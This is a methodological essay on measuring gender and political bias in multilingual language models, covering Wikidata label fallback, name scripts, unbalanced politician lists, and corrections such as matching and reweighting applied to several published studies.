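When an item has no label in a reader's language, Wikidata's website shows a label from another language. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add termbox language code mul to reduce redundancy in Wikidata Labels* describes the order in which the software looks for this fallback label. The software first tries related languages, so a reader of Austrian German sees the standard German label, and a reader of Taiwanese Chinese sees one in traditional characters or, if there is none, simplified characters. If no related language has a label, the software shows the English one.

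Users still copied names from English labels into Catalan, Czech, Danish, Spanish and Norwegian even where fallback already worked, according to a list of open questions on Wikimedia Phabricator. The copies took editors a great deal of work to make and burdened the query service.

Wikidata's developers therefore created a default label for all languages, with the language code "mul". The software now looks for a label in related languages, then for the default label, and then for the English one. The developers classed the work as a formal goal in July 2022. Their plan on Wikimedia Phabricator has four rounds of changes on a test site, followed by a limited release on Wikidata, and they have since marked the goal as resolved. In June 2026, according to Wikimedia Phabricator, programmers on another Wikimedia project were combining their own code for the "mul" fallback in one place.

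Editors see a message that the default is "used for all languages with empty labels and aliases", but the developers expected people to use it mainly for names in Latin script, where there was the most repetition to remove. A Hindi reader who looks up a little-known Danish politician will therefore usually still see the name in Latin letters.

Unlike the website, the query service does not automatically fall back to default labels, so a query for French alone will miss a politician whose name exists only as one. As editors stop copying names, a French list could shrink from year to year even though every name is still available. People with only a default label may also be among those missing from Kronk's audit.

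### A Hindi list longer than the English one

The lists in *Quantifying Gender Bias Towards Politicians in Cross-Lingual Language Models* don't follow this pattern, because the Hindi list is slightly longer than the English one. The table below counts men and women together. Its last column shows how many names each list would have if politicians on the English list had labels in the other languages as often as people in Kronk's audit do.

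| Language | Men and women on the list | More than the English list | Number expected from Kronk's audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 251,196 | – | 251,196 |
| Arabic | 251,488 | 292 | no figure |
| Hindi | 251,736 | 540 | about 46,000 |
| Chinese | 253,396 | 2,200 | about 104,000 |
| Russian | 254,259 | 3,063 | no figure |
| Spanish | 277,380 | 26,184 | about 136,000 |
| French | 287,035 | 35,839 | about 157,000 |

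Kronk's figures are five years newer than the list and cover people in all occupations, so the last column is only a rough guide. Still, it would be surprising if nearly every politician had a name in Hindi when fewer than one in five people overall do.

Many of the Hindi names are probably English fallback labels. If the Copenhagen-led team requested Hindi labels and used English ones where Hindi was missing, the Hindi list would contain everyone on the English list, plus the few people who have only a Hindi name. The same method would make every other list at least as long as the English one, and all six are.

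ParaNames gives some support for this. Sälevä and Lignos removed names in the wrong script and used 103,803 Urdu names to train a translation model. About 80% of the items went to training, so Wikidata probably had around 130,000 Urdu names of people, places and organisations that also had an English version. Urdu is closely related to Hindi but uses the Arabic script, and the Hindi list has nearly twice as many names for politicians alone. Arabic had at least 500,000 names in ParaNames, so a genuine Arabic list of 250,000 politicians is more plausible.

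This is an inference, and some evidence is against it. *Quantifying Gender Bias Towards Politicians in Cross-Lingual Language Models* reports that names were entered "as written in that particular language". In its counts of trans and non-binary politicians, four people are missing from the English column but appear in all six others. Under a simple fallback rule, each of them would need a name in Arabic, Chinese, French, Hindi, Russian and Spanish but none in English, which is unlikely. The Arabic, Hindi and Russian lists also had slightly fewer politicians of unknown gender than the English one, although a fallback rule should never shorten a list. These discrepancies involve a few dozen people and could arise if the queries ran on different days. They suggest that the procedure was more complicated than a simple fallback, but they don't make 250,000 genuine Hindi names much more plausible.

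The team released its dataset on GitHub, a site for sharing code and data, so a count of the letters in the Hindi names would settle the question. Sälevä and Lignos worked out a method for this. They drew up a list of permitted scripts for each language, used software to identify the script of each character in a name, and took the commonest one as the script of the name. They then dropped names in the wrong script, such as a Russian label that reads "Canada". To measure how mixed a language's names were, they used entropy, which in its general form is

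H = −Σ p(s) log p(s)

where p(s) is the share in script s. H is zero if everything is in one script. The filter reduced the average over all languages from 0.16 to 0.03.

If a fifth of the Hindi names were in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, and the rest in Latin letters, the entropy H would be 0.50 with natural logarithms. But H would be zero for a Hindi list entirely in Latin letters, just as it would for one entirely in Devanagari, so the share of names in the right script is a better check than entropy.

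### Why the French and Spanish lists are longer

At least 12% of the people on the French list are missing from the English list, so they must have a French name but no English one. Copying names from English cannot explain this, because it adds only people who already have an English name. The team reported that every politician had a Wikipedia page in at least one of the seven languages, so the data could include a mayor with an article only in French Wikipedia. It could also include local politicians from Spain and Latin America with articles only in Spanish Wikipedia.

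This is consistent with Kronk's finding that only 62.5% of people have a French label, because the audit included nobody with only a French name.

Using a politician's English label when Wikidata has none in the target language would cause few errors in French and Spanish, because newspapers in those languages usually print the same name. In Hindi, Arabic, Chinese and Russian, the English label would be in the wrong script.

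### How the choice of people can look like a language effect

Researchers who don't use fallback labels have a different problem, because they have to drop politicians who have no name in the language being tested. Suppose that in both English and Hindi, a model describes famous men favourably 70% of the time, famous women 60%, and all other politicians 50%. The English list has 100 famous politicians and 900 others. The Hindi list has the same 100 famous politicians but only 100 of the others.

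| | English list | Hindi list |
|---|---|---|
| Famous men (70% favourable) | 80 | 80 |
| Other men (50% favourable) | 720 | 80 |
| Famous women (60% favourable) | 20 | 20 |
| Other women (50% favourable) | 180 | 20 |
| Average for men | 52% | 60% |
| Average for women | 51% | 55% |
| Gap between men and women | 1 point | 5 points |

In Hindi, the gender gap looks five times as large, and the model's output seems more positive about politicians generally. Both differences come from the larger share of famous people on the Hindi list. Women make up 20% of both lists, so checking the ratio of men to women would not reveal the problem.

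The Copenhagen-led team's English, Arabic and Hindi lists are nearly the same length. So if fallback labels were used for missing names, the lists contain nearly the same people and this effect is small. It could be larger when the French or Spanish results are compared with the others.

### When the name is in the wrong script

Fallback labels create a more basic problem for the team's design. The model received only a name and a blank for an adjective, so the name's script was the main sign of the input language. The team put the blank before the name in English, Hindi, Chinese and Russian, so the text would be identical in all four languages if the name were in Latin letters.

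The results would still differ between languages, because the team kept only words from each language's treebanks. Some differences in sentiment could come from the words available in each language. A "Hindi" result would show which Hindi words the model preferred beside a name in Latin letters, which is not how Hindi readers usually see politicians' names.

The appendix to the preprint of *Quantifying Gender Bias Towards Politicians in Cross-Lingual Language Models* reports that one version of multilingual BERT produced only 30 distinct Hindi adjectives for all the male politicians and 30 for all the female ones, although the team asked for 100 per name. In Chinese, it produced 53 for each gender. Nearly every politician must have received the same words, so differences between men and women could come only from the probability the model gave each word. XLM-RoBERTa, a newer model, produced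 over 300 Hindi adjectives for each gender, so its results are better evidence for Hindi.

Even a label in the right script can contain more than a name. Editors sometimes add a word in brackets to tell two people apart, as in "Wang Lina (boxer)". The Russian label for this athlete includes the Russian word for "boxer", while the Spanish label is just the name. Sälevä and Lignos deleted all such bracketed words. They could seriously distort a gender test, since a Spanish label ending in "(política)" would reveal that the politician is a woman.

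One of the team's tests reduces the script problem by examining, for each language, only politicians from countries where that language is official, whose names are more likely to be in the local script. The team also tested the most popular politicians separately, and reported no significant patterns in these additional experiments. But restricting politicians by country means each language is tested on different people, often with a different share of women. Among people of all occupations in Kronk's audit, women are 18.1% of those recorded as using German and 47.2% of those recorded as using Czech. The test can therefore show whether there is bias within a language, but it is a poor basis for comparing languages.

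### Whether women's names are translated less often

There is little direct evidence on whether label coverage in Wikidata differs by gender. Kronk reports coverage for everyone combined, and neither ParaNames nor Kaffee and colleagues' study of label editing separates men from women.

Women's share of the politician lists is about 18% in all seven languages, but this doesn't rule out a gender gap in missing names if the lists contain fallback labels. A woman without a Hindi name would then stay on the Hindi list under her English one, so the ratio would not change. The few extra people on the longer lists are weak evidence too. The Arabic list has 259 more women than the English one but only 33 more men, and the Hindi list has 255 more women. Women might be more likely to lack an English name, but the similar surpluses make something particular to the English list a likelier cause.

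The best indirect evidence comes from Hollink and colleagues' study of Members of the European Parliament, which found that women had articles in about as many Wikipedia editions as men. A Wikidata item linked to an article usually has a label in that article's language, so editors probably label the women's items about as often as the men's. The result may not hold for Hindi or Swahili.

A researcher could answer the question for politicians by counting labels in the right script for men and women from the same country and decade of birth. Without that matching, the count would be misleading because women on the lists are more recent on average, and editors may be more likely to translate recent politicians' names.

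### Using only people named in every language

The simplest remedy is to compare languages only on politicians who have a genuine name in each of them. The researcher requests each label without fallback, checks its script, deletes anything in brackets, and keeps the people who pass in every language. In the invented example, this leaves the 200 people on the Hindi list, and the gender gap is five points in both languages. The researcher can then compare each politician with themselves:

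D = (average of s₂ − s₁ over the women) − (average of s₂ − s₁ over the men)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the politician's scores in the first and second languages. If D is zero, the gender gap is the same in both. Anything about a politician that raises both scores equally, such as fame, cancels out. A difference can remain because of the model rather than the list, if the model learned more about someone in one language than in the other.

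Default labels need a separate rule because a label in Latin letters is a reasonable name in French or Spanish but not in Hindi, Arabic, Chinese or Russian.

The shared list would be much shorter. At Kronk's rates, no more than about 46,000 of the politicians on the English list would have a Hindi name. If having a name in one language didn't make a name in another more likely, only about 6,400 people would have names in English, French, Spanish, Chinese and Hindi. The true number should be well above that, because famous people tend to have names in all five languages. Even 6,400 people would include about 1,100 women, enough for a margin of error of roughly three percentage points on a figure near 50%.

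A bigger drawback is that the shared list favours famous people. In the example, the five-point gap is correct for the 200 people with names in both languages, but the gap among all 1,000 politicians is one point. A study should therefore report the full English result beside the shared one. If a language such as Swahili has very few names, the researcher can compare it with English on a separate shared list, so it doesn't shorten the list for every other language.

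Software could also fill in missing names. Sälevä and Lignos trained a small model to convert names between English and 17 other languages, including Arabic and Russian but not Hindi. Kaffee's 2021 thesis found that results improved when software first decided whether to translate or transliterate a label. Filling in names this way would keep obscure politicians on the list, but the model under test may not recognise a generated spelling that differs from the one used in newspapers and Wikipedia. Its response would then depend on the sound of the name rather than on the politician.

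## Experiments that change only the politician's name in a sentence

In a 2025 study, Elbouanani and colleagues measured how much a politician's name changes the sentiment a model finds in a sentence. They put the names of 1,319 politicians from Wikidata into each of 450 news sentences and asked seven models, in six languages, what sentiment the sentence expressed towards the politician. That made 593,550 questions per model in each language, and nearly 25 million in all.

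The main result was that the models scored politicians of the left and centre more positively than those of the right and far right. But three quarters of the politicians were men, and this share varied between political groups, so part of a gap between parties could be a gap between men and women.

### The sentences

The sentences came from MAD-TSC, a collection of sentences from European news outlets, each labelled for its sentiment towards one person. The researchers took 150 positive, 150 neutral and 150 negative sentences. They rejected sentences that made sense only for the original person, such as one about Angela Merkel's coalition talks with the Social Democrats. They kept one criticising José Manuel Barroso's decision to meet the president of Uzbekistan, since any politician could have held such a meeting.

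They then wrote a male and a female version of each sentence by hand, changing "his personal affairs" to "her personal affairs", for example. Replacing one man with another changes only the name, but replacing a man with a woman also changes a pronoun in English, and in Arabic it can change the verb as well. A gap between men's and women's scores can therefore come from these words as well as from the names.

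Each model saw nine worked examples before the test sentence. All three negative examples were about women, one about Marine Le Pen and two about Merkel. Le Pen, who leads the French far right, was also on the test list and received one of the lowest scores. The example about her could have pushed the models towards negative answers for her, and perhaps for other far-right names. In their 2026 study, Elbouanani and colleagues replaced the names in their examples with an X and also ran prompts without examples. They found the same political pattern each time, so the Le Pen example probably doesn't explain the main result.

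### The list of politicians

The researchers took each politician's party and the party's political position from Wikidata. Wikidata often gives a party several positions, so they numbered the positions from −3 (far left) to 3 (far right), averaged them, and rounded away from the centre. For example, a party recorded as both right (2) and far right (3) averages 2.5 and counts as far right. The researchers rounded this way because the groups near the centre were much larger than those at the extremes. As a result, the far-right group can include parties that Wikidata's editors place partly in the mainstream right.

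They then took the politicians whom the news mentioned most in each country and alignment, with more names from alignments that had few politicians and fewer from those that had many. They left gender unbalanced because balancing it would have removed too much data. The far-right group was 90% male, so including equal numbers of men and women would have meant dropping eight of every nine men, or 80% of the group.

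### Measuring inconsistency

For each sentence, the researchers calculated the entropy H of the labels that a model gave across all 1,319 names, the same measure that Sälevä and Lignos used for mixed scripts. A model's inconsistency in one language is the average H over the 450 sentences. H is zero if every name gets the same label. With three labels, its maximum is ln 3, or about 1.10, when each label goes to a third of the names. All 42 pairings of model and language had some inconsistency.

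Inconsistency measures how much the name matters, but not whom the model favours. It also depends on the make-up of the list. If a model labels a sentence positive for every woman and neutral for every man, for example, its inconsistency on that sentence varies with the share of women on the list.

| Women's share of the list | Entropy for that sentence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.33 |
| 25% | 0.56 |
| 50% | 0.69 |

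The model behaves identically on all three lists, but the entropy on the last is twice that on the first. It is safe to compare the seven models with one another because they were all tested on the same names, but not to compare their inconsistency with a figure from another study's list.

### Scores by political alignment

The researchers averaged the sentiment for each politician's name and compared it with the overall mean. Politicians on the left, centre-left and centre scored above the mean, and those on the right and far right scored below it. The pattern appeared in all six languages and was stronger in English, French and Spanish than in Russian, Arabic and Chinese. Larger models had stronger biases. In Arabic, for instance, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters had no clear bias against the far right, but the version with 70 billion did.

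The order of the groups varies somewhat. GPT-4o-mini in Arabic scored the right significantly lower than the far right (p = 0.007). In the published significance tests, all 56 values for GPT-4o-mini in English are identical to those in Chinese. One set must be a copy, so the results for one language are missing.

The scores of individual politicians show how much reputation matters.

| Person | Average sentiment |
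|---|---|
| Giovanni Falcone, Italian judge | +0.14 |
| John F. Kennedy | +0.13 |
| Jacinda Ardern | +0.12 |
| Donald Trump | −0.23 |
| Marine Le Pen | −0.28 |
| Joseph Stalin | −0.34 |
| Nick Griffin, former leader of the British National Party | −0.36 |
| Heinrich Himmler | −0.55 |
| Adolf Hitler | −0.81 |

A few notorious people can therefore lower a group's average. If the eight alignments were the same size, each would have about 165 people, and Hitler and Himmler alone would lower the far-right average by about 0.008, assuming the researchers' method put them in that group.

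### Invented names and the gender gap

The researchers repeated the experiment with control names. For each politician, GPT-4 generated a name to fit the person's gender, birth year and country. With these names, the models became more consistent and slightly more accurate, and the differences between political alignments largely disappeared. A gender gap remained, with women's names averaging +0.03 and men's −0.01.

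Because the researchers measured scores against the overall mean, the two averages cancel out when weighted by the shares of women and men on the list:

0.25 × 0.03 + 0.75 × (−0.01) = 0

If the list had equal numbers of men and women, the same models would give +0.02 and −0.02, still a gap of 0.04.

The gap matters for the political result because the alignments have different shares of women. If w is a group's share of women, f the average score for women's names and m the average for men's, then

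group average = m + w × (f − m)

With 10% women, as on the far right, the average is −0.01 + 0.10 × 0.04, or −0.006. A group with 35% women would average +0.004. The two groups differ by 0.01 even though the models have no information about their members' politics. The 35% is only an example because the researchers did not publish the share of women for every alignment, but they reported that women were overrepresented on the left. Even an all-women group would average only 0.036 above the far right.

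A difference of 0.01 is much smaller than the 0.40 between Ardern and Le Pen, but those two are among the most extreme names. It would be fairer to compare it with the gaps between whole alignments, which the 2025 paper presents as charts. The 2026 study reports both gender and political gaps as numbers, and the effect of the gender mix is larger there.

The control names also allow a more direct correction, because each real politician has an invented counterpart of the same gender, birth year and country. A researcher can subtract the counterpart's score from the politician's and average the differences within each alignment. This removes the effect of the gender mix, provided that the models treat real and invented women alike. The researchers charted the two sets of names separately, but the averaged differences would estimate the political effect better than either chart alone.

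### What an invented name still reveals

The control names were supposed to carry no political associations, but the five highest-scoring and the ten lowest-scoring ones probably did.

| Highest | Score | Lowest | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talita Ribeiro | +0.036 | János Sárközi | −0.057 |
| Miyu Hoshikawa | +0.036 | Vladimir Antonov | −0.057 |
| Alyssa Verhaegen | +0.035 | Miklóska Szalaj | −0.055 |
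| Anushri Desai | +0.034 | Boris Aksyonov | −0.049 |
| Dante Mirabello | +0.034 | Reginald Tyndall | −0.044 |
| | | Stepan Lysenko | −0.043 |
| | | Lázaro Trujillo | −0.041 |
| | | Vladimir Khamatov | −0.037 |
| | | Vladimir Vasiliev | −0.037 |
| | | Boris Gromov | −0.036 |

Boris Gromov is a real politician, a former Soviet general who governed the Moscow region from 2000 to 2012. Three of the other surnames belong to well-known political figures: Sergey Aksyonov, who heads the Russian-installed government of Crimea; John Tyndall, who founded the British National Party; and Rafael Trujillo, the dictator of the Dominican Republic. Some of this may be coincidence, since several of the surnames are common. But the researchers made such overlaps easy, because they told GPT-4 to avoid real names but listed only the names it had already invented as ones to avoid. They suggested checking in future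 that neither the first nor the last names are politically charged.

A name also suggests a country, which a model may associate with particular politics. Three of the ten lowest-scoring names begin with "Vladimir", and a model trained mostly on critical news about Vladimir Putin's government may score them lower for that reason. Elbouanani and colleagues noted that Russian names were overrepresented on the far left, so a penalty for Russian names lowers that group's average, just as a bonus for women's names raises the left's average.

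Invented names also remove more than a politician's party. The researchers concluded that political attributes are the main source of the bias, because it largely vanished when invented names replaced the real ones. But replacing "Adolf Hitler" with a stranger's name removes everything the model has learned about him, including his crimes as well as his party. A model with no bias between left and right could still score far-right politicians lower, because more of those who make the news have been involved in scandals or violence. The invented names therefore show that the bias depends on who the politicians are, but not how much of it depends on party.

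### The 2026 study and the size of the gender gap

In 2026, Elbouanani and colleagues tested a larger set of 16 open-weight models, the newest from the Qwen3 family, on a list of politicians that was about a fifth women. The models judged sentiment, the politicians' leadership, the intent behind their policies and the seriousness of their misconduct. GPT-5.1 wrote the sentences. To check that these resembled real ones, the researchers scored politicians with both kinds of sentence, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.93 for Llama 3 70B in English.

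Scores in this study are in standard deviations, so they can't be compared directly with those from 2025.

| Group | Average score |
|---|---|
| Women | +0.075 |
| Men | −0.019 |
| Left, centre-left and centre | +0.040 |
| Right and far right | −0.052 |

The gap between women and men (0.094) is about as large as the gap between the political groups (0.092). If the political groups had 35% and 10% women, the gender mix alone would account for about 0.024 (0.25 × 0.094), or about a quarter of the political gap.

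That is an overestimate, because the confounding works in both directions. If women are more often on the left, some of their higher average comes from politics. The two effects can be separated by assuming that the list has only two political groups of equal size, with 35% women on the left and centre and 10% on the right. In that case, 78% of the women and 42% of the men belong to the left and centre, a difference of 36 points. If p is the true effect of politics and g the true effect of gender, then

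p + 0.25 g = 0.092

g + 0.36 p = 0.094

The solution is p ≈ 0.075 and g ≈ 0.067. About 18% of the observed political gap would come from gender, and about 29% of the observed gender gap from politics. These percentages depend on the invented shares and on the assumption that the two effects are additive. Even so, both biases would remain after the correction.

Some results can't be explained by the far right being mostly male. The gender gap was widest in the leadership task, where the ten highest-scoring politicians were all women. If gender made no difference, the chance of that on a list with a fifth women would be about one in ten million. A group with few women should score low in this task, but far-right politicians averaged +0.017 and the others −0.003. If the far right on this list was as male as in 2025, its gender mix reduced its advantage. When the models judged the intent behind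 a policy, far-right politicians scored −0.131 and the rest +0.017, a gap of 0.148. That is more than six times the 0.024 that the gender mix could produce at the average gender gap.

Newer models were not less biased. The average magnitude of the scores was 0.217 for the newer Qwen models and 0.182 for older ones of the same size. The study left out closed systems such as GPT and Gemini because testing them at this scale would have cost too much.

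### Tests in which gender cannot play a part

Researchers can avoid the effect of gender imbalance by changing something that has no gender, such as a party. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) asked models to vote on real parliamentary motions and changed the party named as the proposer of each one. GPT-4o-mini had a strong bias against right-wing parties in all three countries studied, the Netherlands, Norway and Spain. The older GPT-3.5-turbo had a pronounced bias against two of these parties, the Dutch PVV and the Spanish Vox.

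Because party names have no gender, the results for party names are the best evidence that the bias against the right does not come from a shortage of women. Other models had different patterns. Llama 2 favoured BBB, a Dutch agrarian populist party. NorskGPT, a Norwegian model, favoured the left-wing SV but disfavoured the far-left R and the centre-right H.

Another option is to compare only men. For *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026), researchers had a model play voters with invented biographies and asked how much each voter supported posts on X. They presented identical posts under the names of three Spanish party leaders. Support fell most under the name of Santiago Abascal, the leader of Vox, and the researchers compared this drop with the penalty that Elbouanani and colleagues had found. Because the test included only one leader per party, it can't separate the effect of Vox from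 the effect of Abascal himself.

In the same experiment, differences between the politicians' own posts affected support more than any change of name did. Without a name attached, Abascal's posts had an average support of −0.35, compared with 0.47 for Pedro Sánchez's and 0.28 for Alberto Núñez Feijóo's. Adding any name lowered support, perhaps because a politician's name makes a post look partisan.

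### Asking models to describe political figures

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages, using simple, open-ended prompts such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, the same model then read its own description and rated the writer's opinion of the person, from very negative to very positive. After dropping refusals and descriptions of the wrong person, the researchers had 257,417 ratings.

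Their names came from Pantheon, a database of famous people drawn from Wikipedia, though they took the spelling in each language from Wikidata. They kept people born after 1850 who were still alive in 1920 and had a Wikipedia summary in all six languages, which makes missing names unlikely. They then ranked everyone by a popularity index:

AHPI = ln L + ln v − ln CV

L is the number of Wikipedia editions with an article about the person, v is the number of page views outside English Wikipedia, and CV measures how unevenly the views are spread over time. All social activists, political scientists and diplomats stayed on the list. Politicians and military personnel needed a score of at least 13, and people in less political occupations needed 15 or 16. Since the index is logarithmic, a score of 16 means about 20 times as much popularity as a score of 13. The final list had 2,137 politicians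 and military personnel, just over half of the total.

Buyl and colleagues broke the list down by occupation and birthplace but not by gender. Most of the people on it are probably men, because so many are politicians or soldiers from a period that began in the nineteenth century. The popularity index may have lowered the share of women further, because it gives higher scores to people with articles in many Wikipedia editions. Hollink and colleagues found that the few members of the European Parliament with articles in almost every edition were mostly men.

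A mostly male list affects this study less than it would affect a study that reports a single bias score, because Buyl and colleagues compared models that all described people from the same list. They found, for example, that Google's Gemini rated people linked to progressive values more highly than xAI's Grok did.

Gender can still affect such a comparison if the models differ in how they rate women relative to men. Suppose model A rates women 0.10 higher relative to men than model B does, on the study's scale from 0 to 1. If women are 40% of the people linked to equality but 15% of the whole list, model A will seem to favour equality by an extra 0.025 (0.10 × 0.25), even if both models rate equality's male supporters the same. The researchers have published their data, and Wikidata records a gender for nearly everyone this famous, so anyone could count the women linked to each value and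 repeat the comparison for men and women separately.

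## Ways to correct for an unbalanced list

Drawing equal numbers of men and women from a mostly male list corrects only the gender ratio. Matching each woman with a similar man can also remove differences in country, period, party and fame.

### Reporting men and women separately

The easiest correction is to publish the results for men and women separately, with the number of people in each group. *Demographics and Democracy* by Yang, Han and Baldwin, also circulated as *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), provides a good example of what a single overall figure can hide. It introduces EuroParlVote, which links about 22,000 European Parliament speeches to the speakers' votes.

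Five models guessed whether the speakers in a test set of 1,548 speeches were men or women. Men accounted for 59% of the set. Meta's LLaMA 3.2, the smallest model, misclassified 71% of the women as men and 18% of the men as women. Its overall accuracy was 60%, barely better than answering "male" every time. The table applies these error rates to sets with other shares of women.

| Women's share of the speeches | LLaMA 3.2's accuracy | Accuracy of always answering "male" |
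|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 50% |
| 41% (the test set) | 60% | 59% |
| 18% (as on the long Wikidata lists) | 72% | 82% |

The model's accuracy rises as the share of women falls, although it makes the same mistakes in every row.

GPT-4o had an overall accuracy of 61%, almost the same as LLaMA 3.2, but it performed much more evenly across the two genders. Its F1 score for women, which combines the share of women that a model finds with the share of its "female" answers that are right, was 60, compared with 37 for LLaMA 3.2. After further training on 5,000 speeches, about 45% of them by women, LLaMA 3.2's F1 score for women fell to 20, even though its overall accuracy rose slightly, to 60.7%, which on its own would have looked like an improvement.

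*ParlAI Vote* (Lin, Mao and colleagues, 2025) turned the benchmark into a website where users can break down a model's errors by gender, age, country and political group. These breakdowns can show that a model treats men and women differently, but not why. GPT-4o's explanations of its wrong guesses suggest that politics and age played a part. It tended to guess "female" for far-left members because they spoke about equity and justice, and it misclassified members over 70 unusually often.

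### Drawing equal numbers of men and women

Many researchers would rather drop men until the numbers match. The cost of this depends on the standard error of the gap between the two groups:

SE = σ × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the two groups, and σ is the standard deviation of the scores, which the formula assumes is the same in both groups. The table uses the counts from the English list in *Quantifying Gender Bias Towards Politicians in Cross-Lingual Language Models*. The last column gives the 95% margin of error for a yes-or-no score that splits about evenly.

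| Comparison | People in each group | Standard error, in units of σ | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All men and all women | 206,493 and 44,703 | 0.0052 | 0.5 points |
| Equal numbers of men and women | 44,703 and 44,703 | 0.0067 | 0.7 points |
| All men and the non-binary and transgender group | 206,493 and 66 | 0.12 | 12 points |

Dropping 161,790 men, or 78% of them, raises the standard error by only 28%, because most of the error already comes from the smaller number of women. It also cuts the number of names to test by almost two thirds. The loss of precision hardly matters on a list this long.

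Dropping men at random has no benefit when measuring the simple gap between men's and women's averages, except that the test takes less compute. Equal numbers help with measures that depend on the ratio of men to women, such as ordinary PMI scores, but the PMI difference does not need this correction.

Neither equal sampling nor weighting can make estimates for the group of 66 more precise. Counting each person 677 times would match the number of women, but the information would still come from 66 people. Even if they were compared with an unlimited number of men, the standard error could not fall below 1/√66, or 0.12. Lowering it to 0.05 would take about 400 people in the group.

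The table also shows that chance is rarely the main worry on a list of 250,000 names. A gap of 0.02 standard deviations would be nearly four standard errors, and so highly significant. But a gap that small could easily arise because the women are younger on average, or because more of them belong to parties that the model scores highly. The formula also treats every name as independent evidence, which may overstate the precision of the estimate, since models could respond similarly to names from the same country.

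### Reweighting and matching

Reweighting means counting some people more than others so that each group has the desired share. To make the English list resemble the world's parliaments today, with 27.5% women, a researcher would count each woman 1.54 times and each man 0.88 times. This corrects an average over all politicians but does not change the gap between the averages for men and women, because all women have the same weight, as do all men.

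Changing the gap requires weights that depend on something else, such as period. The general method is to compare men and women within each period and then average the differences:

adjusted gap = Σ π(k) × [F(k) − M(k)]

F(k) and M(k) are the average scores of the women and men in period k, and π(k) is the weight that the researcher gives that period. k can also stand for a country, a party, or a combination of period, country and party.

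The invented parliament used earlier is a convenient test because its 159 women entered more recently on average than its 1,041 men. Suppose a model favourably describes 40% of the politicians from the oldest period and 45%, 50% and 60% of those from successive later periods, regardless of gender. The correct gender gap is then zero.

| Method | Apparent gap in favour of women | Standard error, in units of σ |
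|---|---|---|
| Use everyone | 6.1 points | 0.085 |
| Draw 159 men at random | 6.1 points on average | 0.112 |
| Match each woman with a man from her period | 0 | 0.112 |
| Weight the men to match the women's periods | 0 | 0.089 |
| Weight the women to match the men's periods | 0 | 0.122 |

The last two rows differ because uneven weights lose information. Researchers commonly estimate the loss with the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², where w is each person's weight. Weighting the men to match the women gives the 1,041 men an effective sample size of about 595, which is still plenty. Weighting the women to match the men gives the 159 women an effective sample size of only about 72, because each of the nine women from the oldest period has to stand in for 32 men. A researcher who wants to know how a model treats the women actually on the list should therefore weight the men. Weighting the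 women instead estimates how the model would treat women in a parliament where they were spread over the decades as the men were, and that estimate depends largely on a handful of people.

An adjustment like this can remove almost all of a raw association, as one chapter of Stańczak's thesis, *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024), shows. The chapter examines whether the grammatical gender of nouns for objects affects the adjectives that people use with them in German, Hebrew, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. The raw association, measured as mutual information (the average of PMI over all pairs of words and genders), was between 0.24 and 0.55 in the main version of the analysis. After the researchers averaged over the nouns' meanings, as the formula above averages over periods, it was below 0.001 in every language. This result may not carry over to politicians, whose gender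 may well matter to a model even after every adjustment.

Matching has the same purpose as weighting, but it selects people instead of weighting them. For each woman, the researcher looks for a man from the same country, period and party who is about as famous, and drops the unmatched men. This is easy to explain and check, but each extra attribute makes a match harder to find. The researcher also drops women who have no suitable match in their party and country, so the results may not apply to all the politicians on the list.

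The cost is also more noticeable on short lists. The 1,319 names in the 2025 study by Elbouanani and colleagues include about 330 women. Comparing them with all the men gives a standard error of 0.064, and comparing them with 330 matched men gives 0.078. Good matches can win some of this back. If the scores of matched pairs have a correlation of ρ, the standard error becomes

SE = σ × √(2(1 − ρ)/n)

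where n is the number of pairs. A correlation of 0.3 would bring it down to 0.065, almost the same as using everyone.

Fame is the most debatable attribute to match on. If newspapers write less about women because they are women, the difference in fame is part of how society treats female politicians, and matching removes it from the result. This is reasonable in a study of how a model responds to gender itself, but a mistake in a study of how it describes the women who are actually in politics. Using control names is another way to hold country and birth year constant, but it removes the effect of everything the model has learned about the real person.

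### Checks on the list of 250,000 politicians

The Copenhagen-led team repeated part of the analysis on smaller sets of politicians rather than matching or reweighting its list. The thesis gives the details.

| Check | Politicians compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Official language | Those from countries where the language is official | No difference, except for slightly more negative words in English |
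| Fame | The 10,000 mentioned most often on Wikipedia, for each language | No difference |
| Birth year | Those born before and after 1 January 1946 | No difference |

Fame can create a false gap between men and women only if the women on the list are more or less famous than the men and the model scores famous people differently. The team checked the second condition. If famous politicians get no more negative words than the rest, a difference in fame can't explain a difference in negative words, whatever the make-up of the list. The same argument applies to birth year.

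The team's check is reassuring only about the average negative sentiment of the words, which the team charted separately for men and women. The charts don't cover positive words or the PMI scores behind the finding that models associate women with looks and marital status. A model could use equally few negative words for politicians born in 1920 and those born in 1970 and still call more of the younger ones "divorced".

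None of the checks covers political party, which later studies found to matter a great deal. Each check also covers only one attribute at a time, so it could miss an effect confined to a combination, such as recent politicians from a few countries.

In the fame check, better-known politicians did not get more negative words. This casts some doubt on the team's suggested explanation for the English exception, that politicians from English-speaking countries get more negative words because they are better known. Something else about these politicians may be responsible.

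Another chapter of the thesis avoids lists of people altogether. Martinková, Stańczak and Augenstein wrote sentences in Czech, Polish and Slovak such as "The woman is ___" and had models complete them, with men, women, people in general and non-binary people as subjects. With this method, researchers can write as many test sentences as they want about the smallest group. In Slovak and Polish, the models produced the fewest hurtful completions for non-binary subjects, but the researchers suspected that the models had simply responded to the word "person". This kind of test also can't show how a model treats a particular non-binary politician.

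### Starting from an official roster

A researcher can also avoid Wikidata's gaps by starting from a parliament's own list of members. In most parliaments, though, the ratio of men to women is far from equal, so the researcher still has to report results by gender and compare similar people.

EuroParlVote is the clearest example of a benchmark built from a complete roster. Yang and colleagues took seven years of European Parliament roll-call votes, covering more than 1,200 members, from the website HowTheyVote.eu. They kept only members who both spoke in a debate and voted for or against the motion, so the benchmark favours members who speak often and leaves out abstentions. They inferred gender from the pronouns in English Wikipedia articles and used the Parliament's member lists to fill the gaps.

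Besides guessing the speaker's gender, the models had to predict the vote from each speech. They predicted the votes several times, with different gender labels in the prompt. Every speaker was labeled "male" in one run and "female" in another.

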